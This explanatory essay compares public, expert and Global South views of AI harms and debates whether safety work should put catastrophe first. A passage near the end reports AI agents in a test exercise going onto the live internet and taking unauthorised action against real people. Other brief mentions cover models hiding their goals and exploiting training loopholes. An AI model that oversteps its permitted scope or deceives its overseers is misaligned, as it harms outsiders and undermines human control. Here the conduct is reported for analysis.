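# Who worries about which AI harms, and how that shapes safety priorities

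## The harms in question and how concern is measured

People worry about different harms from artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect it to take their jobs, while others fear false information, unfair treatment by automated systems, fraud and hacking, or a catastrophe that kills millions. These differences matter to AI safety, the research and policy meant to stop AI systems causing serious harm, because experts and money are scarce and someone has to choose which harms to address first.

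That choice does not obviously match public opinion. In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% of the nearly 52,000 Americans it questioned in late 2025 worried about AI taking jobs, the most common worry on its list. Anthropic also builds AI systems and, like its main competitors, publishes rules on which dangerous abilities in its models trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, shows that such rules mainly cover weapons, hacking and AI systems acting beyond human control.

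The companies may be neglecting what people care about. Or job loss may be a problem for labour ministries, and a company's safety team may be right to leave it alone. Or the survey and the policies may not conflict at all, since the survey measures how many people feel uneasy and the policies cover events that would be very bad if they happened. Distinguishing these possibilities requires careful use of terms and even more careful use of numbers.

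### The kinds of harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, into three groups according to how the harm comes about. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence for the report. It is part of a series that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England.

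Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Criminals clone the voice of a relative or a company executive and talk the victim into transferring money; in some documented cases executives have authorised payments of millions. The group also takes in fake sexual images of real people, political manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. (Company policies usually speak of CBRN weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

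Malfunctions can cause harm that nobody intends, as when a chatbot invents a court precedent and a lawyer cites it in a brief. Malfunctions also include loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In both cases, the system typically does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Loss of control covers most existential risk, meaning the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is, and some think it implausible.

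Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society and the economy, even if every single system works as its makers intended. Job loss belongs here. Bengio and colleagues report several studies in which employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. Research from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

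The three groups sort harms by how they arise, not by how large they are. An engineered pandemic would be malicious use and a loss of control would be a malfunction, yet both count as catastrophic risks, meaning sudden harm on a very large scale. Job loss could also be severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave five of the risks, including "inequality and unemployment", more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even assuming that governments and companies take practical steps against them.

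Saeri and colleagues defined a "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Those two thresholds match only if one death counts the same as a loss of $100,000, and a wave of layoffs could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. So an expert who sees a catastrophic risk in unemployment and another who sees one in bioweapons may be picturing events of very different severity.

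Some fears fit more than one group. A person who selects "misinformation" in a survey may mean a foreign propaganda campaign, which is malicious use, or a chatbot that makes things up, which is a malfunction. The classification of bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair treatment of some groups by an AI system, has changed more than that of any other harm. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists it under malfunctions, alongside loss of control, but the edition published a year later no longer lists it.

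| Harm | Place in the 2025 edition | Place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hacking, weapons | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| False information | Malicious use if deliberate, malfunction if not | Malicious use if deliberate, malfunction if not |
| Bias | Malfunctions | Outside the scope |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Job loss | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
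| Loss of privacy, environmental damage | Systemic risks | Outside the scope |

### Safety and ethics

Bias was still unsolved when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They chose this scope because the science is least developed there and because other bodies were taking up the broader concerns. The change matches a long-disputed division between AI ethics and AI safety. Many researchers place discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions under AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems do to people and groups, and reserve "AI safety" for harm from highly capable systems through misuse or loss of control.

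People disagree about where one field ends and the other begins. A model that wrongly turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group causes serious harm, so on the broad definition it is a safety problem. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Read literally, this definition counts a translation system that works flawlessly as safe even if it puts ten thousand translators out of work. The same document nonetheless has a section on the labour market.

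Experts around the world still study bias. In July, the United Nations (2026) announced the preliminary report of its own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. The report covers human rights, the economy, the environment and child safety as well as security. The label still matters because a government with an AI safety institute, or a company with a safety team, has to decide what those people work on.

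### From a fear to a priority

A threat model is an account of a feared harm that specifies who or what would cause it, how, and to whom. For example, a person without laboratory training uses a chatbot to fill the gaps in their knowledge, grows a pathogen and releases it in a city. Unlike the general claim that AI is dangerous, this is a threat model because each step suggests something to test or block.

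*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes how to assess the risk of misuse. The analyst considers who might do harm, their motives, and what the AI system would add to what they can already do. The analyst then identifies plausible pathways to harm and estimates the damage. Finally, the analyst sets a threshold at the level of ability where access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to do severe harm, compared with existing tools. A model that reaches the threshold gets extra safeguards.

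Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and keeps that field's assumption that there is always an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the term "risk modelling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. In the case of job loss, thousands of employers each make an ordinary staffing decision without meaning any harm. It is also hard to name the test score at which a model becomes a danger to employment. Some companies define threat modelling more narrowly. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes it as identifying how hostile actors could use AI to produce "specific – and in this instance catastrophic – outcomes". An analyst who starts from that definition will leave out bias and unemployment, however common or well documented they are. In what follows,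 "threat model" has the wider meaning, which includes harms with no attacker.

A threat model affects safety priorities only when someone with time, money or authority acts on it. Researchers choose which failures to study, and funders choose which projects to support. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, offered up to £200,000 each to projects on protecting societal systems from AI harms. Companies write thresholds into their policies, and governments turn some of those practices into law. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable. As in many other fields, the people exposed to a harm therefore depend on others to take their fears seriously.

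### Three ways to ask about concern

How would anyone know what people fear? Surveys go about it in three main ways, and the results do not convert into one another.

The most common way to measure concern is to give people a closed list of harms. Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms, asked them to flag the ones that concerned them personally, and had them rate their worry on a five-point scale. Because everyone sees the same items, this method is good for comparing harms or groups of people, and it works on very large samples. But it misses any fear the researchers left off the list, and it may prompt people to report fears they had never thought of. The results also depend on which ratings the researchers count as concern. Anthropic counted every answer from "somewhat worried" upwards, so its 64% figure for jobs includes both people who are a little uneasy and people who are very worried.

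An open-text question lets respondents answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories afterwards. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. One question, the team explains in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, was "What worries you most about AI?" The answers show what is on people's minds before anyone suggests an answer, but sorting them takes judgement. "I don't trust what the big companies will do with it" could go under surveillance, concentration of power or job loss. A researcher who writes about misinformation may also think extinction quite possible, and just not have put it first. The team answers the question in the article's title with "Our survey suggests not". This is fair if it means that extinction is not the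 foremost worry of most researchers, but an open-text question cannot show how likely they think extinction is.

For the same reason, a fear will usually score lower in an open-text survey than on a closed list, where respondents only have to tick a box to agree. Any difference between the 64% and the share of researchers who bring up jobs unprompted would largely reflect how the two surveys asked the question.

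Surveys also measure concern by asking for probability estimates. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and gave participants one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited this to the next 100 years, and the third to cases where humans are unable to control advanced AI systems. The last two cover narrower events, so consistent forecasters should never give them a higher probability than the first.

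Unlike a worry score, an estimate of this kind can be multiplied by the size of the harm and weighed against other risks. But it is also fragile. On the first wording, the median answer was 5%, while a minority gave numbers high enough to raise the mean to 16.2%. A headline could accurately use either figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the organisers of a Harvard event put an adapted version of the question to their audience. People who attend an event on AI risk are hardly a random sample, but the wording had also changed, the answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

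Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports two further criticisms of the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who was invited to take part but did not reply, suspects that such surveys over-represent junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. The other criticism is that guesses about the distant future may not be informative at all. Saeri and colleagues tried to improve their experts' estimates with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This helps to clear up misunderstandings, but the answers are still opinions, and the team describes its percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies.

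### Worry, ranking and likelihood

The three methods measure different things. Worry is a feeling, and people can worry a lot about every harm at once. In a ranking, they have to choose between harms. An estimated likelihood is a claim about the world that can be right or wrong. How much people worry about a harm may not match how likely they think it is. A parent who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% may worry about nothing else, and a retired teacher may be certain that AI will destroy jobs without being worried at all.

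Anthropic's survey shows how easily the first two get mixed up. People could rate as many fears as they liked, but they had to choose three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases was the most common hope, at 48%, while 64% feared job loss. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures. If everyone uses all three choices, the average hope gets about 18%, so 48% is a high score and doesn't show that hope for cures is less widespread than fear of job loss.

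Experts can rate two risks as equally severe on average but give them different chances of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 to both "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, and "competitive dynamics", the pressure to release systems before they are safe. Yet the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The margins of error overlap, so this gap is only weak evidence of a real difference. Still, on these estimates, someone who cares most about the worst case would rank dangerous capabilities higher, while someone who cares about average harm would rank the two equally.

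The dispute over priorities turns on whether to put first the harms that worry the most people or the harms that would be worst. Critics say AI safety work follows the fears of a narrow group of researchers, funders and companies, and neglects harms that far more people face or expect. Those who put catastrophe first answer that mass death or a permanent loss of human control would be so bad, and so hard to undo, that even a small chance of it deserves priority over more widely shared worries. Advocates of a wider agenda want safety work to cover both everyday and catastrophic harms, and want the public to have a say in how much attention each gets.

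## The case that safety work follows a narrow group's fears

Critics of the safety field argue that a small group, mostly Western and technically trained, defined "AI safety" around harms that could reach people like themselves, since a runaway AI system or an engineered plague would kill the rich along with the poor. In their account, harms that other people were already suffering, such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error, were classed as "bias" or "ethics". Grants, company rules and government institutes then followed that definition, and the people already suffering harm got little of the help.

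Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a large part of this argument in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligent machines had attracted millions of dollars and distracted people from the sexism and racism of systems already in use. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, Crawford suggested that affluent white men may see an AI "apex predator" as the biggest threat, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here".

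The best-supported step in this argument is that someone chose the narrow definition of AI safety from several options. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and bias under the heading of safe systems (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). A year later, during the first global AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the same breadth on principle and argues for approaching every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. The critics disagree about why the narrow definition won and how much of the existing field is worth keeping.

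### From who takes part to who counts as human

The mildest version of this case came from the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, in their 2023 *Science* article "AI safety on whose terms?" In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar's research group describes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A sociotechnical study of a hospital's triage software, for example, would include whether nurses feel able to overrule it.

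In November 2023 Lazar co-organised a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). One of the hosts, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, said that much safety work notably omits community advocacy groups. Someone could agree with all of this and still think catastrophe is the greatest danger.

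Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, go much further. In a 2024 paper, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle any intellectual task, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The link is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to improve themselves beyond human limits, which they say eugenicists developed. They group it with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Of those six, effective altruism and longtermism matter most for safety priorities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

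According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures in the movements it studies, reports on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres found that the movements had overlapping members, billionaire donors, a preoccupation with IQ, and a shared story in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a public conversation between Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist, who explains how ancestry of this kind could lead people to neglect wrongful arrests. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future, whereas 1.3 billion live in severe poverty today. If every possible person counts equally, cutting the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>48</sup> saves ten billion lives on average, which is more than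 the number of people in poverty, so almost any harm to the living looks small by comparison. Gebru adds that this reasoning suits rich donors, because it lets an employer treat racial discrimination in a factory as minor next to saving humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, accuses the AGI movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, accept this history but centre their argument on an idea from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. She argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all humans, and ranks Black and Indigenous people below him. Silva and Oduro think the definition of AI safety repeats this error. Whoever defines safety decides whose well-being stands for humanity's, and so "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

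Silva and Oduro cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told Rolling Stone that the possibility of machines replacing humans as the apex intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They reply that this ranking depends on who defines catastrophe. They consider anti-Blackness, which justified slavery and colonialism and reorganised labour, land and knowledge across the world, to be a catastrophe already, whether or not the safety field calls it one.

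Thresholds for catastrophe give this argument some support. Saeri and colleagues used a financial threshold of $100 billion, which is more than most African countries produce in a year. A harm could therefore ruin the entire economy of one of those countries without meeting the threshold, while the losses from an ordinary bad day on the American stock market would exceed it.

Silva and Oduro also make the stronger claim that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed and not at all on how severe the harm is. They can point out that none of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample names Black communities in its abstract. But job loss doesn't fit this claim well. Programmers in rich countries may also lose work to AI, and company safety policies mostly leave that out too. A rule about sudden mass harm fits the policies better than a rule about who is harmed. However, a rule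 written in neutral terms can still produce lopsided results, and much of Silva and Oduro's argument depends only on that possibility.

### How a system can pass its tests and still do harm

Gebru and Torres make a technical argument that does not depend on eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI for safety, because it has no specific application to test. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for.

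Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, break into networks or help with a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise once an institution uses the system, and they include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, failures in particular languages, and decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo calls the fears about powerful models legitimate, but she argues that international efforts increasingly measure model risks and overlook deployment risks.

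Medical translation is one of Orembo's examples. A developer might test a new model before release and find that it won't help anyone grow a pathogen, can't break into a company's network, and shows no signs of deception. A rural clinic might then use the model to translate prescription instructions into a language that barely features in its training data, and "antibiotic" might come out as "insecticide". A mother who read those instructions would sensibly not give her child the medicine, and the infection would get worse. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has highlighted this exact translation error.

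The tests worked as intended, but they were designed to catch models that are too capable, and this one wasn't capable enough. Whether the mistake hurts anyone depends on the clinic. A pharmacist who speaks both languages will probably spot it, but nobody will if a nurse working alone hands out the printout without reading it. Orembo calls risk "relational" because the same model can cause harm in one clinic and not in another.

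Testing the model's medical vocabulary in the patient's language before release would have caught this error, which is why Orembo wants African languages in international safety benchmarks. Some of her other examples are harder to catch by testing. A credit-scoring system may predict very accurately which of a bank's past customers repay their loans and still shut out a market trader who has never had a payslip. The bank's tests would miss this because it has no records of people like her. No test of the model could reveal that an automated welfare system lacks a right of appeal, and fixing that requires an appeals office rather than more testing.

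Safety rules can fail in the same way when governments copy them from other countries. Orembo argues that the usual instruments depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures. A company's transparency report, for example, may change nothing where no regulator or journalist can act on it.

Singh and Vale take this further in an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They argue that whether a risk is existential depends on a population's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the threat itself. If companies in rich countries replace offshore workers with chatbots, the loss may threaten survival in places with no safety net. Orembo also calls deployment risks existential. This stretches the word a long way, because the collapse of a region's main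 industry could be a disaster for millions of people without causing human extinction. Anyone who puts extinction first because it is irreversible will still have that reason if other harms are also called existential.

Not all African critics want new terms. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) adopts the risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report* and calls them the gold standard. It raises the concern that influential states will focus on the technical side of safety and overlook socio-economic harms, to which Africa is more vulnerable.

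### Does it matter who had the fear first?

A threat model that comes from a narrow group can still be correct, just as an asteroid would stay on the same course if only Swiss astronomers were worried about it.

Several replies to Gebru and Torres make this point. *Against TESCREALISM*, an angry blog post by an effective altruist, compares the argument to condemning a person for having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather. The post also disputes that effective altruism has eugenicist roots, arguing that it grew out of the work of the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, none of whom its author considers a eugenicist. (Torres would disagree about Singer, citing a 1980s book in which, by Torres's account, Singer endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies.) A longtermist's reply, *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, complains that critics look at the movement's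 roots and ignore its practice and motives.

Ozy Brennan gives a more careful answer in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, granting that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on shared and controversial assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will get very strange very soon. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay leads to deaths, both start from those assumptions. If the same assumptions can lead to both views, they don't explain why safety researchers have the fears they do.

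Brennan's own explanation is that people disagree about the facts. People who think AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry most about AI, while others will worry more about climate change. Torres similarly says in the Truthdig conversation that the movement's two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody.

Brennan also denies that people who worry about AI rely on tiny probabilities and enormous future populations. Most of them expect advanced AI well before 2100 and think the danger is considerable. If AI had a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 400 million, which anyone could take seriously without counting future generations. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, far fewer than malaria kills in a year, and only someone who gives great weight to future people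 would put AI first. Brennan's claim that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it" is therefore about right for high probabilities but wrong for low ones.

The field's narrow make-up is a fairly good reason to suspect that its list of harms is incomplete, but a poor reason to doubt the harms already on it. People tend to notice the harms they run into. A team in San Francisco can describe a bioweapons plot well and never hear that its model's translations fail in a Kenyan clinic. Even Brennan wants to hear more from people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

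To change priorities, though, the critics also have to show that the omitted harms are serious enough to compete with those already on the list, and that safety researchers can do something useful about them. Someone who is good at finding hidden deception in a neural network, for example, may be no help in setting up a welfare tribunal.

Critics also claim that money and attention followed the definition, leaving less for other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this "distraction" argument into causal steps and finds several of them weak. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but probably because they were already rich and powerful. Warnings about extinction may also strengthen the case for regulating today's systems. A donor who pays for research on loss of control might otherwise have paid for vaccines, in which case work on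 discrimination lost nothing. To show a loss, critics would need to identify money or official attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

People who make this case would also need evidence that a more varied group would have chosen different priorities. People in Nairobi, Manila and Detroit might rank wrongful arrests and lost wages highest, or they might be just as afraid of bioweapons as the people who set priorities now.

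## The case for putting catastrophe first

People who put catastrophe first compare harms by how bad each would be, how likely it is, whether anyone could recover from it, and how many people are already working to prevent it. They would keep this priority even if hardly anyone were afraid of a catastrophe. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, concludes in *The case for reducing existential risks* that humanity's "first priority should be to survive".

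### Severity and permanence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), rates a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its severity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. A fatal car crash is as severe as possible for the people it kills, but it affects few people. Extinction ranks highest in both scope and severity, so it is a more serious risk than a lesser disaster that is equally likely.

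Bostrom also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it. Bostrom calculates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for that long.

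Permanence also matters to someone who cares only about people alive today. Societies mostly make technology safe by trial and error. After a wrongful arrest, a court can free the prisoner, award compensation and restrict the software involved. This doesn't undo a year in jail, but it does protect the next person. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction.

The strength of this argument depends on ethics as well as facts. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead takes a position on four questions that greatly affect the conclusion. Beckstead holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that each extra period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should gamble on tiny chances of enormous gains. Beckstead concludes that reducing existential risk is probably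 the most urgent global priority.

### An expected-harm example

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. The first corrects errors in medical AI systems and is certain to save 1,000 lives. The second does research on loss of control and lowers the chance that AI will kill everyone this century, whatever that chance is, by one part in 10,000. Eight billion people are alive now, and another 800 billion will live later unless humanity dies out. These numbers are invented, except for the rough size of today's population.

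If the chance of extinction is 5% and the donor counts only people alive now, the expected toll is again 400 million deaths. The research cuts that toll by a ten-thousandth, so it saves 40,000 lives on average. That average combines a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving everyone with a near-certainty of saving no one.

| Chance of extinction | Future people count for nothing | Each counts 1% as much as a living person | Each counts fully |
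|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 80,000 | 4,040,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1,600 | 80,800 |
| One in a million | about 1 | about 2 | about 81 |

The table gives the average number of lives the research saves; the medical programme saves 1,000. At 5% the research does better whatever the donor thinks about future people, and at one in a million it always does worse. At 0.1% the result depends on how much future people count. The research does worse if they count for nothing, but better if each counts for a hundredth of a living person. Replacing the 800 billion with Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> and counting future people fully would give a million lives saved even at one in a million.

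The one-in-10,000 figure matters as much as the probability, and nobody knows the true figure. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counts a risk as more serious if people can change its probability. If the research achieves nothing, every number in the table is zero. The example also counts only deaths, so it leaves out harms such as wrongful arrests.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley warn against basing government policy on the value of future generations. Someone who thinks it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed should accept extreme sacrifices by the living for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would never agree to that. They argue instead from the interests of people alive today. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, and on plausible estimates many ways of preventing catastrophe pass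 that test even if future people don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley take their estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They combine these into at least a 17% chance of an event that kills five billion people or more. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

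AI accounts for more than half of that risk, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. With the AI risk set to zero, the same calculation still gives a little under half a percent, several times the risk from cars. But that result supports spending on pandemics and nuclear weapons, so anyone who wants to put AI first has to defend the AI estimates.

### How likely is it?

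In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

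The statement gives no probability of extinction, and it calls preventing extinction "a" priority alongside others, which is weaker than putting it first. The press release also says people must deal with the harms AI is already causing. The statement did establish that prominent experts took the danger seriously, but critics could still reply that the dangerous systems didn't exist yet.

That reply no longer works for hacking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network only in April. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry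 out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI said its results support that rating for both models, and a typical successful run by the newer one cost $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also found limits. The model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the older model, but none of the "elite" ones. Breaking into a network is also far from killing millions of people, but it is one step in several threat models that end that way, and someone can now do it cheaply if the safeguards fail.

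There is less evidence on loss of control, but the risk is no longer purely hypothetical. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) went onto the live internet and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so people could still stop these systems.

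None of this gives a probability of extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put existential risk from all sources at 10–20% this century, but he conceded that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement. They can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate at the Harvard event rose from around 50% to around 70% after about an hour of talk and discussion. I would not trust anyone to divide up a budget using such unstable estimates.

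Bostrom answers that not knowing is no reason to relax. If nobody can tell whether a cave has a hungry lion in it, it is sensible to stay out. Reassuring calculations can also be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. This is a good argument against complacency at one in a million, but it also applies to high estimates. Someone who is sure that the risk is 90% should also allow for a flaw in their reasoning and lower their estimate.

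### Neglect and specialisation

Even if two harms were equally bad and equally likely, it would make sense for the next researcher to work on the one with fewer people studying it, since the first few people can pick the most useful problems. Laws and institutions already deal with discrimination. An American lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Courts hear such cases, regulators can act on them, and a large literature in AI ethics covers detecting and measuring bias. Courts have no comparable experience with AI systems that conceal their goals from their developers.

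Far fewer people work on loss of control. To give some idea of the scale, AISI wrote on its blog in February 2026 that its programme for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, was funding 60 projects and had raised £27 million in total. Advocates of specialisation conclude that people with the rare skills this research needs should work on loss of control and leave discrimination to lawyers, regulators and ethicists. A safety team that also took on unemployment would probably handle it worse than labour economists would, and would have less time for work that hardly anyone else can do.

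The argument from neglect works best in countries where the other institutions function. Where courts and regulators are as weak as Orembo describes, a trader has nowhere to take a complaint about a credit-scoring model, so for that trader, discrimination is neglected too. Even in a rich country, a rejected applicant may never find out that a model was biased. The argument also gets weaker as more people join the field, and it doesn't settle whether attention to catastrophe takes anything away from other work.

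### Support from the Global South

Some people base this case on conditions in Africa. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect that systems that could match or surpass people at economically valuable work would do particular damage where institutions are weak, armed conflict is common and economies depend on cheap labour. For example, a foreign power that now supplies drones to one side in a civil war might later supply autonomous weapons. A government might also use AI to monitor its opponents if the country's courts won't stop it.

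Abungu and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human well-being and cause mass death or extinction. They think mass death would be especially unjust if it struck the Global South through technology that rich countries had built mainly for their own benefit. Many communities there have traditions of caring for future generations, they say, and extinction would violate those traditions. Concern for people not yet born therefore doesn't have to come from the longtermism associated with Silicon Valley.

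They argue that national laws offer limited protection because people can get around a block on software that runs abroad. They want governments in the Global South to form coalitions and pressure AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

The paper only partly supports a narrow agenda, because its six dangers include economic decline and the subordination of local cultures, which company safety policies mostly leave out. Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the paper is poor evidence of what Africans in general fear. But it does show that someone can come to worry about catastrophe by thinking about weak courts and civil wars.

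*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) turns this concern into a taxonomy of severe risks. To qualify, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual GDP. It must also be sudden and would not have happened without advanced AI. For each risk, the analyst identifies the source of danger, the weakness that lets it do damage, and how far people are exposed to it. A model that helps someone make a toxic agent is the same source of danger everywhere, but threatens more lives where hospitals are already struggling.

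Ireri and colleagues found no distinctly African way for an AI system to acquire the wrong goals. A model that learns to exploit a loophole in its training will do so wherever it is used, though African conditions, such as languages with little training data, may expose the fault sooner.

### Where catastrophe begins

The 5% rule answers part of the objection that rich countries define catastrophe to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic set their financial thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues point out that a $200 billion loss would be about 6% of Britain's annual output, which Britain could cover by borrowing, but about 150% of Kenya's. Under their rule, the threshold is about $180 billion for Britain, $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

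| Who sets the threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
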